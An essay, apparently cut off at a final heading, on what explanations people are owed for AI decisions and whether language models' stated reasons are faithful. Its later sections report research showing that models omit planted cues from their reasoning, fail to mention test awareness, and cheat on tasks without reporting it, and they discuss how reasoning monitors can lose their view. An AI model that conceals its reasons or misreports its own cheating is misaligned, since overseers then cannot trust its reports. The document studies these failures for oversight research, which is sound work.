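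Philosophers offer three main arguments that people are owed an explanation, and the arguments differ on who is owed one and what would suffice. Three cases help to compare them. In the first, a company's model rejects a job applicant before anyone has read her form. In the second, a model correctly advises a patient to stop taking a drug, but neither her doctor nor the developer can say how the model arrived at the advice. In the third, a man asks a chatbot for a poem for his sister's birthday.

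### Acting on a decision and contesting it

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a statistical model to score its schoolteachers, and the city used the scores to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the teachers could find nobody to tell them why they had lost their jobs. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues from cases like this to a moral right:

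1. People have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means having a say in the rules, planning their conduct to meet them, and getting mistakes put right.
2. The interest is weightiest in institutions where some people have authority over others and which nobody can realistically avoid, such as courts and welfare offices.
3. Opaque decisions threaten this interest.
4. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
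5. Nobody could reasonably reject a duty to explain because of what it costs.
6. People therefore have a right to explanations from such institutions.

The claim that only an explanation will do is open to challenge. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs. He was qualified, but every application included a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had recently been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the federal authorities. Nobody had explained the rejections to Behm, but a piece of evidence was enough for his father to file the complaint, and evidence is easier to produce than an explanation.

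Vredenburgh replies that most applicants don't have a father who is a lawyer. Someone who learns that she was turned down for a job because of her credit score probably won't know that the employer treated the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign. Unless she learns why the employer thought the score was relevant, she can't see that there is anything to dispute.

A simple explanation may leave out what the person needs, while a detailed one may be too hard for her to follow and too expensive for the institution to prepare. Vredenburgh proposes requiring only the general rules and the reasons for them, and providing free experts, like the caseworkers who help people deal with welfare offices.

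Knowing the general rule a program follows can be enough to correct its mistakes. An Australian program searched for welfare overpayments by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earns 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claims benefits. The program divides her 13,000 dollars by 26 and assigns 500 dollars to every fortnight, so she wrongly appears to have been earning while she claimed. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing how the program had handled their own files.

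An employer that screens applications with a language model has no rule written by a person that it could publish, because the model's criteria came from training. Vredenburgh suggests building a simpler model that imitates the opaque one, but concedes that the imitation may be inaccurate and give people an illusion of understanding. What the institution owes people then depends on the stakes. If it is imposing harms or distributing things people are entitled to, it must not use a procedure that gives them no chance to learn how to meet its rules. If it is distributing benefits for which people compete, a rough explanation can be enough, provided that it leaves the competitors equally well placed. If little is at stake, people have no right to an explanation.

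On this argument, the employer owes the rejected applicant its criteria and its reasons for them, although Vredenburgh leaves open how far the right extends in the labour market. The patient also has a claim, since she can hardly avoid the health system and has to decide what to do. To choose well, she needs to know what supports the advice, what the alternatives are, and what happens if the advice is wrong, but she doesn't need to know how the model works. The man with the poem has no claim, since he can ask for another verse if he dislikes one.

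Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that the wrong can occur earlier, when the decision is made. In their view, decision-makers owe consideration to the people they decide about, and using an opaque system sometimes violates this duty. Suppose the employer can't tell whether the model's output depended on the applicant's ten years of experience or on her writing style. The applicant may then have a complaint even if she never asks for reasons, and a well-written letter afterwards would not resolve it.

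### Answering for power

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, is less concerned with the person on the receiving end than with everyone else:

1. Power over other people is open to objection even when its holders use it well, because it conflicts with freedom, with equality, and with people's collective control of their own affairs.
2. Good results do not remove the objection. The powerful must also follow proper procedures and have the right to be in charge.
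3. When they govern and the stakes are high, a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether they meet these conditions.
4. Citizens can find out only if the powerful can explain how they reach decisions and who makes them.
5. The powerful therefore owe explanations, mainly to the political community.

Lazar uses an example to argue that legitimacy requires publicity. A town uses a computer to pick a hundred residents at random as litter constables. It notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up a wrapper that you didn't drop. The town did appoint this person, but nobody can check, and it is hard to see why you should obey. Lazar concludes that the town tried to grant authority and failed, because authority depends partly on people being able to recognise it.

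If a welfare office uses a secret rule to turn down someone who wasn't entitled to the money, Lazar's view is that the public has a complaint even if that person has none, because officials are exercising power in the public's name and the public can't tell how. Since the explanation is owed to the public, officials can explain a sensitive system in confidence to elected representatives, as armed forces do, if they worry that applicants would game it once they knew how it worked.

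Lazar wants the powerful to disclose the rules they apply, the data they rely on, and the people responsible for each step, and to show that they treat like cases alike. Lazar calls technical accounts of a model's inner workings "not essential", which seriously limits how far the argument supports interpretability research. But Lazar also wants evidence that a system responds to features that matter for the decision, and company documents can't provide this for a language model. Tests on matched pairs of applicants provide some of this evidence, and edits to a model's activations, like those of Karvonen and Marks, can provide more.

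Lazar defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. One shop choosing a cashier hardly does that, but the maker of a screening model that thousands of employers use comes much closer. Lazar makes a similar point about COMPAS, a program that informs decisions about whether to detain defendants before trial. The head of the company that owns it could affect decisions in dozens of American jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt one definition of fairness over another. Giving the patient advice on a drug is not governing, but a health service that used a model to ration appointments with specialists would be governing.

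If the man asks for a rude poem about a politician and the chatbot refuses, Lazar counts the refusal as governance. Lazar complains that with GPT-4, nobody outside the company can tell whether a refusal comes from a separate filter, the original training or the fine-tuning. The public can then demand to know the rule about political satire, even though the man has no claim to an explanation of how the chatbot wrote his poem, since its choice of rhymes doesn't govern him.

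### Blame and control

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that responsibility follows control. A person can fairly be held responsible only if she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen otherwise. If a candle burns down a house, people blame whoever lit it, but if it explodes, they blame the manufacturer. The owner has control because she knows what the product will do, either from an operating manual or, with candles, from common knowledge. This isn't true of a machine that learns, because no manual can list what it will do and its maker can't read what it has learned. People often can't supervise it either, because it is too fast or because they bought it to avoid needing an expert. Matthias infers that nobody has enough control over a growing number of machine actions to take the blame for them. Since society won't give up such machines, it faces a responsibility gap.

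One of Matthias's examples is a system that looks for cancer cells in images of lung tissue, for use in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more likely. In the example, a healthy woman is wrongly diagnosed with cancer, and she loses money and is badly frightened as a result. According to Matthias, the programmer did the best that anyone could and can't justly be held responsible if the machine's limitations were known beforehand.

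That lets people off too easily. The designers chose how many false alarms to accept, and whoever ran the clinic chose to give patients the results without arranging a second test. They knew that some healthy people would get bad news, though not which ones. Matthias argues that this kind of statistical knowledge doesn't help establish responsibility. But we blame a driver who speeds past a school and hits a child, even if he couldn't have predicted which child he would hit. Matthias also accepts that a company might be responsible for selling self-adjusting lifts if it didn't properly warn buyers of the dangers.

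Many of Matthias's machines also keep learning while people use them. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so the developer can test the same version that the public will get. The remaining gap concerns failings that nobody had reason to look for. Before Betley and colleagues reported their results, a developer could hardly have foreseen that fine-tuning a model on insecure code would cause damage beyond code, but developers have now been warned.

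The argument about blame therefore supports a duty to investigate models and publish what goes wrong, more than a duty to explain a model's output to a particular person. An employer can't claim to be surprised that its screening model is biased, because researchers have published many experiments on such bias. Nobody needs to take the blame for a weak poem, and the patient who got correct advice suffered no harm for which anyone could be blamed. If the advice had been wrong, one would ask what evidence the hospital had when it started using the model.

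### Are people any easier to explain?

A loan officer may decide in the first few seconds because the applicant is well dressed, and then sincerely cite her income as the reason. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that much human decision-making is opaque in this way, and that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard. When officials explain themselves, they give a few sentences of the kind people ordinarily use to justify what they do, and nobody expects them to describe what happened in their brains. Zerilli and colleagues object to the idea that an explanation should ideally describe a machine's inner workings, but they don't reject a right to explanation.

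Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the double standard argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones. The second is that, if they are, the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports a psychological explanation for why this concern is so common. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people demand more from algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

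Lazar replies that explaining an institution's decision doesn't require reading anybody's mind. A hiring panel can produce the job criteria, the interview notes and the names of those who voted, whatever its members privately felt. An employer that uses a model can keep equivalent records. This seems right, but it concedes much of the objection, because a single procedural standard for people and machines doesn't require access to the internals of either. The reply also works less well once a model has replaced the panel, because the employer can show what instructions the model received but not which criteria it applied.

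The other premise is weaker. Even if a model and a recruiter were equally opaque, there could be good reason to demand more from the model, because every employer that uses it shares its errors. If a qualified woman applies to ten employers, each with its own recruiter, and each recruiter has an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting her, the chance of ten rejections is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten employers instead use the same model, which wrongly rejects 20 per cent of qualified people and always gives the same answer to the same form, her chance of ten rejections is 20 per cent. The average number of wrong rejections per person is two in both cases, but with the shared model they all fall on the same fifth of qualified people, who get no offers. Behm's run of rejections looks rather like the second case.

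Real models give somewhat variable answers, and real employers give them different instructions, so the contrast is usually less stark. Using one model in many places also has an advantage, because researchers can test it thoroughly and its developer can repair it everywhere at once. Gao and colleagues gave each model thousands of matched pairs, more than any human recruiter would agree to judge. But this is a reason to require such tests, and so to treat models differently from people.

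People can also be held to account for a bad decision in ways that models can't. A tribunal can question a recruiter, compare her answers with her emails, and punish her if she lies, though even her honest answers may be wrong about her own motives. Anyone can question a model too, but the answer is more text from the same system, and the model can't be punished for a false answer. Any penalty has to fall on a company or a person. That company or person can answer for choosing and checking the model, but that doesn't explain why the model rejected a particular applicant.

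The double-standard objection refutes the claim that an applicant has a right to a report on a model's weights and activations, but it doesn't show that employers may treat a model like any human recruiter.

### Proven results

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. The ethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy matters more than explanation in medicine. Most people would probably agree if they had to choose between a treatment that doctors understand and a mysterious one that works better. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had made a more general argument about computer simulations in 2018, that one can be justified in trusting the result of a reliable process even if nobody can follow its steps.

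Lazar answers that the medical case has three special features. Researchers can measure whether a treatment works, patients in a good health system have reason to trust their doctors, and doctors want roughly what their patients want. These features are often missing elsewhere. If a judge detains a defendant because a program predicts that he will be arrested again, nobody will find out what he would have done if released. Similarly, an employer who rejects an applicant doesn't discover whether she would have been good at the job. Lazar also thinks that results aren't all that matters when someone has power over others, which is why dictatorship is objectionable even when the dictator is wise and kind.

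Even in medicine, a language model's trial results may not hold in the clinic. A drug trial tests a fixed dose on patients with a particular condition, but users can type anything into a language model, and its behaviour can change with details that seem irrelevant, such as the employer descriptions in the hiring experiments.

An average can also hide a group for whom the model works badly. Suppose a model gives correct advice to 950 of 1,000 patients. It could be right for 873 of the 900 patients under seventy (97 per cent) but only 77 of the 100 who are older (77 per cent). An eighty-year-old patient who is told that the model is right 95 per cent of the time would be misled about her own case, even though the figure is accurate.

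If the hospital has evidence from patients like her, though, the objection seems right about the patient. She and her doctor both want her to get better, and they can usually find out later whether the advice was good. An account of the mechanism might help researchers guess where the model will fail next, but the hospital can act without one and not wrong her. It would wrong her if it passed on the advice without evidence from similar patients, however fluently the model explained itself.

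### Guidance and oversight in place of explanations

Most people use language models to complete tasks. González Barman, Wood and Pawlowski (2024), in *Beyond transparency and explainability*, argue that these users need instructions more than explanations of the technology. The instructions should cover which tasks a model does well and which it doesn't, how to write and refine a request, and how to check the output efficiently. A practical advantage of such guidance is that one can test whether people who follow it do better at their tasks.

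This is good advice for the man with the poem, who might learn to give the chatbot a few facts about his sister and check that it hasn't invented others. It is even better advice for a doctor or a recruiter. But the rejected applicant never used the model and may not know it exists, so a guide to using it well helps her only by making the recruiter more careful.

Herrera and Calderón (2025), in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, propose that institutions should carry the trust that understanding can't. Their framework has three stages:

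- **Reduce** the opacity that is avoidable. In one of their examples, a welfare agency sends out automated rejections without reasons. After an audit it adds specific grounds for refusal, references to the rules, and a way to appeal.
- **Bound** the opacity that remains. A health agency might use a model only for non-emergency referrals, require a person to review unusual predictions, and use tools that estimate which inputs mattered.
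- **Delegate** trust to oversight, through audits, ethics boards, and bodies that hear complaints. What these bodies find can send the system back to an earlier stage, or back to its designers.

Their example of automated lending is the most instructive because it shows explanations failing. Similar applicants receive very different explanations, customers can't use them, and marginalised groups do worse, though no one can trace the disparity to a single factor. The regulator stops relying on explanations and instead requires the banks to publish gaps in approval rates, submit to continuing audits and get recertified before they update the model. It also gives applicants an ombudsperson with whom they can challenge a decision.

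All of these cases are imagined, and Herrera and Calderón say the framework is conceptual and not yet fully worked out in practice. They compare trust in AI to trust in vaccines, which people accept without knowing the biochemistry. But public trust in vaccines is reasonable because somebody ran trials and somebody else checked them. If the public delegates its trust in an AI system to an overseer, the overseer has to know something about the system, and may know no more than anyone else. An ombudsperson hearing a refused borrower's appeal can check that the bank had the right file and compare the borrower with similar ones. If the comparison is unclear, the ombudsperson needs to know what the model responded to, which the explanations had already failed to show.

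Some philosophers would nevertheless drop the right to an explanation. Whether European data protection law already grants such a right is disputed. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the moral reasons for wanting explanations require something difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, think that in most cases the right would be superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way to get what people need. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare to support a general right.

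How rare they are depends on what other protections exist. If auditors regularly test the screening model and a person reconsiders any application on request, the applicant loses less by not knowing why the model rejected her. But she has to decide whether to make the request, and Vredenburgh points out that a right of appeal is of little use to people who can't tell whether they have grounds for one. (Reasons are also of little use where there is no appeal.) An employer could avoid this problem by having a person review every rejection, but the model would then save much less labour.

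### What each recipient can claim

Surveys of explainability usually list more audiences than these arguments support. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025) adopts a list of six: developers, designers, owners, users, regulators and society. Developers and designers need explanations, but mostly to do their own work. The people with a moral claim to an explanation are those who bear the results of a model, answer for its use, or are subject to the power it gives others.

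**The affected person** is owed the reasons for an individual decision if the stakes are high and she couldn't easily have avoided it. The reasons have to be specific enough to act on. A job applicant can't act on "your score was below the threshold", but if she is told "the job requires a forklift licence and we found none on your form", she can get a licence or show where her form lists one. A patient is owed the medical grounds for the advice she was given, as far as anyone knows them, and the model's record with people like her.

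**The deployer** is entitled to know from the developer the limits of use. The employer needs to know which languages and kinds of job the developer tested, which added instructions have caused trouble, and when a person should take over. Without this information, it can't use the model responsibly or defend its choice to the people it rejects. Its recruiters need the same information as practical guidance of the kind González Barman and colleagues recommend.

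**The overseer**, such as a regulator or an outside auditor, needs evidence of how the model tends to behave under given conditions. An explanation of a single decision provides little of this evidence. The overseer needs results from many matched cases, including kinds that the developer did not train the model on, and enough access to run its own tests. If the behavioural evidence is inconclusive, evidence from the model's internals can also help.

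**The public** can demand that a company or agency justify its policy by explaining why it lets a model make this sort of decision at all, who authorised that, and who bears the consequences of the model's mistakes. Publishing the model's weights would not explain any of this, and an agency can explain most of it without understanding the weights.

None of these can replace another. An employer that sends the applicant its overall fairness statistics hasn't told her why it rejected her, and a regulator could read many individual rejection letters without noticing a gap between groups. The applicant's claim is the hardest to satisfy because the reason has to be true of her case, not merely plausible like those the models wrote in the hiring experiments. If an employer can't get such a reason from its model, it should have a person make the decision or use a simpler procedure whose criteria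 it can state.

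## When an explanation of an output is true to the model

Anyone who can prompt a language model can get it to explain an output, but the explanation may have little to do with how the model reached that output. If an employer asks why the model turned down an applicant, the model can write a fluent paragraph about her experience within seconds. In the hiring experiments, the models' written reasons never mentioned the race or gender that had changed the result. An employer that gave the applicant such an explanation would lead her to try to fix something that hadn't counted against her.

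### Convincing and true

An explanation is plausible if it convinces the people who read it, and faithful if it correctly describes what caused the output. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg set out this distinction for language technology in 2020 and warned researchers not to test faithfulness by asking people to rate explanations. The raters can't see what happened inside the model, so their scores measure how convincing the explanation is.

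Suppose a model rejects a warehouse applicant and gives as its reason that she has no forklift licence. She has none, and the job requires one. But when the employer adds a licence to the form, the model still rejects her, and when the employer deletes a line about a women's football team, the model accepts her. The explanation was accurate about the applicant and the job but wrong about why the model rejected her. A faithful explanation would cite the football team, even though that would sound absurd as a reason for rejecting her.

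A completely faithful explanation of an output would not be useful, because it would have to list billions of multiplications. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore suggest treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation given to an applicant can leave out the multiplications, but it needs to mention the football team's effect on the output.

Explanations also differ in scope. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) uses "local" for explanations of a particular output and separates these from research on how the model works inside. "The model rejected this form because it lists no licence" is a local explanation. "The model tends to reject people with gaps in their employment" describes a tendency, and checking it requires looking at many application forms. In the loan experiment, a model judged the same ratio of debt to income in opposite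 ways, so anyone who read only one of the explanations would have inferred a rule that the model doesn't follow.

### Planting a cue

An explanation of an output is hard to check because researchers usually don't know the output's true cause. One test is to plant a cause and see whether the explanation mentions it.

A tester asks a model 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each, then asks them again with a cue added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. Suppose 80 answers switch to the option that the cue names. The tester reads the written reasoning for those 80 and finds the professor in 20 of them. The measure is

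mentions among switched answers / switched answers = 20 / 80 = 25%

In the other 60 cases, the reasoning argues for the new answer as if the professor had never come up.

Some of the 80 would have switched anyway, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. Suppose another 20 answers moved to an option that the cue did not name. Each question has two such options (four, minus the original answer and the cued one), so chance accounts for about 10 moves per option. About 10 of the 80 switches were therefore probably due to chance, and the corrected rate is 20 / 70, or 29 per cent.

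Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in their 2023 paper, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one variant, the cue was an answer suggested by the user. In another, the correct option was "(A)" in every worked example at the start of the prompt. Cues pointing to wrong answers lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on 13 reasoning tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the cue. One question was whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is a plausible sentence about sport. Without the cue, the model correctly explained "outside the eighteen" as a football phrase, but with a cue towards "implausible", it assigned the phrase to a different sport.

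Those models are now several generations old, and developers had not trained them to reason at length before answering. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two that were, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of cue:

- a professor's opinion,
- an answer that the model had supposedly already given,
- a visual mark next to the correct options in the examples,
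- the answer in the question's metadata,
- a piece of grading code that gave the answer away,
- a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

Claude's reasoning mentioned the cue in 25 per cent of the cases where the cue had changed the answer, and R1's did so in 39 per cent. For the grading code and the unauthorised access, which a developer would most want to hear about, Claude's rate was 20 per cent and R1's was 29 per cent. The reasoning that left out the cue was on average longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. When Chen and colleagues did further training that rewarded correct answers, the rate rose at first, then levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on a harder one.

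The measure has several limitations. A model that wrote "I considered the professor's view" under every answer would score 100 per cent, even on questions where the professor's view made no difference. The test also leaves out cases where the cue strengthened an answer the model would have given anyway, and it covers only causes that somebody thought to plant. Scoring also requires deciding what counts as a mention. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) examines how much the results change with the classifier used to decide this.

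Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), reasonably object that the measure confuses incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. Reasoning that omits the professor but works through the chemistry may describe steps that contributed to the answer. The 25 per cent figure does not separate such omissions from the worse case, in which the text claims to have ignored the professor. But for a person who wants to know why she was turned down, leaving out the deciding factor can do as much damage as a falsehood.

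OpenAI's recent tests avoid the first blind spot. A second language model, the monitor, reads the written reasoning and judges whether the planted change affected the answer. The score is the share of affected answers that the monitor correctly identifies, multiplied by the share of unaffected answers that it correctly identifies. If every piece of reasoning mentioned the professor, a monitor that treated each mention as proof of an effect would label every answer as affected and score 1 × 0 = 0.

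OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored lower on these tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the difference came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was often short, sometimes empty or nearly so, and left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. On several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer stretches of reasoning of equal length. It remained on a set of health questions called "Patient Opinion", where the planted change shifted Astra's answers while the reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale. Turpin and colleagues found the same pattern in a far less capable model.

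On the same health questions, Astra's final answers acknowledged the planted information more often than Sol's did. A model's reasoning and its answer are separate texts, and either may include information missing from the other. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies such differences in models with downloadable weights. In another of OpenAI's tests, on coding tasks with no legitimate solution, Sol's reasoning tended to describe a workaround as bypassing the constraint, while Astra's often described it as routinely organizing the code into modules. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment. A cue test that only checks for mentions would probably pass both descriptions.

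### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The cue test shows that something is missing from an explanation, but not what happened instead. For one small sum, researchers have a fairly detailed picture of both. In March 2025, Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36 + 59 =". The researchers built a stand-in network that imitates the model with parts that are easier to label, and used it to draw a diagram of which parts activated which others for this prompt. The diagram shows roughly this:

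1. The early layers represent each number in several ways at once, including its approximate size and its last digit.
2. One path works with approximate sizes. Something near 36 plus something near 60 gives something near 92.
3. A parallel path works with last digits only. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, which the model seems to look up, as a person does with a memorised times table.
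4. Later layers combine the two. If the rough path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, say, the only number in that range that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. But nothing in the diagram corresponds to carrying a 1.

We need not call this a lie, because nothing in training made the model's description of addition match the way it adds. Training text contains many descriptions of carrying, so a model that predicts text well learns to produce them. The text also contains many correct sums, and training rewarded any combination of weights that completed them.

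The model answered immediately and described a method only afterwards. If it had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering, those words would have become part of its input, and the final digits could have depended on them. The explanation would then have been at least partly faithful. Researchers therefore trust reasoning written before an answer more than a justification requested later. An employer that asks the model for reasons after the rejection gets the less trusted kind of explanation.

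Only the internal tracing exposed the false account, because the school method gives the right answer and reads well. But a trace is also an explanation, so it can be wrong too. Researchers test a trace by suppressing or altering a part of the model that is important in it, then checking whether the output changes as the trace predicts. Later in 2025, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* showed in a small artificial case that a stand-in network can match the original's outputs while computing them differently. Tracing also often fails to produce anything readable. Anthropic's researchers got a satisfying trace for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each prompt took a fair amount of skilled labour.

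### Scoring the words of the input

An older approach leaves the model's own account aside and calculates how much each part of the input contributed to the output. This is feature attribution, and its best-known form borrows a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team among its members. Here the members of the team are pieces of text. If there are n pieces, the score of piece i is

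φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

S is any group of pieces that does not include i, |S| is the number of pieces in it, and v(S) is the model's output when it receives only that group. The first bracket is a weight, the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is the change in output when i is added to S. So the score is the average change from adding i, over every order in which the pieces could be added.

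Suppose a loan application shows a gap in employment and a missed payment. The probability that the model recommends refusal is 0.10 with neither fact, 0.30 with the gap alone, 0.20 with the missed payment alone, and 0.80 with both. The gap adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.60 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.40. The missed payment adds 0.10 or 0.50, so its score is 0.30. The two scores add up to the whole rise of 0.70.

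The calculation requires the model's output for every possible group of pieces, and n pieces form 2ⁿ groups. That is about a million runs for 20 phrases and about 10³⁰¹ for a longish application of 1,000 tokens. In practice, programs approximate the result by scoring a sample of groups or treating whole sentences as single pieces.

Reasonable methods also give different results. A simpler method deletes one fact at a time from the full application and records the drop. In the loan example, it assigns 0.60 to the gap and 0.50 to the missed payment, which add up to more than the total rise. Neither method is wrong, because they measure slightly different things. Results also depend on whether one deletes a sentence, blanks it out or replaces it with a typical one, because each gives the model a different text. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found in 2022 that popular attribution methods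 often differ on which features matter most, and that practitioners had no principled way to choose between them. A lender could run several methods and send the applicant whichever explanation looked best.

One can catch a false attribution by deleting the pieces with the highest scores and checking that the output changes more than it does after deleting pieces at random. The edited texts need to resemble real ones. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built a program that made decisions on real files by race alone but ignored race on the scrambled files that two popular attribution methods generate. The attributions then often pointed to features unrelated to race. Comparing pairs of realistic files that differed only in race would have exposed the program.

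Even a correct score shows only which words affected the output, not whether the model treated the gap in employment as a sign of illness, idleness or prison. The applicant might have a different complaint in each case.

### A model's reports on its own states

The addition example suggests caution about asking a model to explain itself, but some of a model's reports about its internal states do depend on those states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025), Anthropic added the direction that represents a known concept to a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an intrusion and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. It almost never reported an intrusion when the researchers had added nothing. A report of an intrusion was therefore decent evidence that a concept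 had been added, but the absence of a report was very weak evidence that none had been.

Another experiment in the same paper produced reports that were partly faithful and partly invented. The researchers put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asked whether it had meant to write it. The model normally replied that the word was an accident. When they also added the "bread" direction to the activations from just before the word, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended and give a reason for it. The report therefore depended on the internal state, as it should, but the reason was false, since the researchers had put the word there.

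These tests can catch a false report because the experimenter planted the correct answer and so knows it. Outside the laboratory, investigators have to compare a model's reports with records of what it did. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did this for cheating, which means completing a task by unintended or unauthorised means. Every model it tested for cheating attempted it. The logs of the models' actions showed the cheating, but the models did not reliably report it when asked, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

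### Training a model to put activations into words

Since 2025, researchers have also trained separate models to describe activations. An activation oracle, which Anthropic presented in December 2025, is a language model that takes in another model's activations and a question in plain English, and answers the question. Researchers train it on activations for which they know the right answers and hope that the skill carries over to other activations. In one test, they gave the oracle activations from a model that had learned to hint at a secret word without writing it, and asked for the word.

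An oracle is a fluent language model, so it can produce a plausible explanation without using the activations it is given. Given activations from a job application, it could write "the applicant lacks experience" because that is a common reason for rejection. Testing with a secret word guards against this, since the researchers know the word and it doesn't appear in the text. An easy check for everyday use is to give the oracle the activations from a different applicant's form. If the explanation stays the same, it did not come from the activations.

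Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* presents a method from 2026 that doesn't need questions with known answers. It trains two models together. One, the verbaliser V, turns an activation vector h into a short text. The other, the reconstructor R, sees only that text and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the error

‖ h − R(V(h)) ‖²

If the text leaves out important information about the vector, the reconstructor can't restore it and the error goes up. This is meant to reward informative text without anyone having to specify the right description.

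Anthropic used the method on its blackmail test. Sometimes the model behaved well and its written reasoning showed no suspicion of a test, but the verbaliser produced sentences such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If those sentences are accurate, the good behaviour is weaker evidence than it looks, and nobody could have learned this from the written reasoning.

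A low reconstruction error shows that the text carries information about the vector, but not that every sentence in it is true. Some details may contribute nothing to the reconstruction, and Anthropic's researchers found made-up specifics in the texts. Themes that recur across many texts are more reliable. In principle, the two models could also develop a private code, in which a phrase produces the right vector but means something else to a human reader.

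The best protection is a control group. Anthropic applied the method to real conversations with users, which were not tests, and suspicion of being tested still appeared in the texts about 4 per cent of the time. The rate was above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 safety tests. A rate just over 5 per cent would hardly differ from the false alarms, so the method is more convincing where the gap is wide. The method is also supported by the fact that the rate moved in the expected direction when researchers made a scenario more realistic or altered the relevant activations directly. Evidence of this kind is suited to comparing groups of outputs, because a single sentence about one applicant's file could easily be an invented detail.

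*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) applies a related idea to unfaithful written reasoning, the problem introduced with the cue test. It uses a description of the model's computation to detect such reasoning.

### Less of the work appears in writing

A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before it produces the next token. It has to write down intermediate results to solve a long problem, which is the main reason to expect written reasoning to contain anything true. Newer models can do more before they have to write. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and gives this as a reason for Anthropic to work on reading activations directly. Anthropic had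 already reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 often registered that it was being tested or graded, and that this awareness was "not always verbalized".

The trend seems to follow from ordinary progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models that predict text better are also better at reasoning without written steps, and that some changes to the network's design also improve this ability. draganover's LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence for the link with text prediction. The post's example of a design change is a "looped" network, which runs text through the same layers several times before it produces a token. OpenAI concedes that a model able to reason without writing may still write out its reasoning, but expects written reasoning to become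 less informative as models improve. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), which reports tests for the UK AI Security Institute, finds that many of the properties that oversight of AI agents relies on are weakening.

Developers can also damage written reasoning by accident. If training rewards reasoning for how it looks, a model may learn to write better-looking reasoning without changing what it does. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses one such case, which Anthropic itself disclosed. A technical error exposed about 8 per cent of the written reasoning to the part of the training program that assigns rewards.

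Training can also make a model's reasoning more revealing. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) adds a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less revealing, and all three improved. The approach needs no monitor or labelled examples, so it avoids teaching a model to please a particular reader. However, informative reasoning is not necessarily faithful. "She has no forklift licence, so reject her" lets a reader predict the rejection even if the football team caused it. Bakker and Anwar did find that monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses, which is a different and perhaps more achievable aim.

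### What incomplete reasoning is still good for

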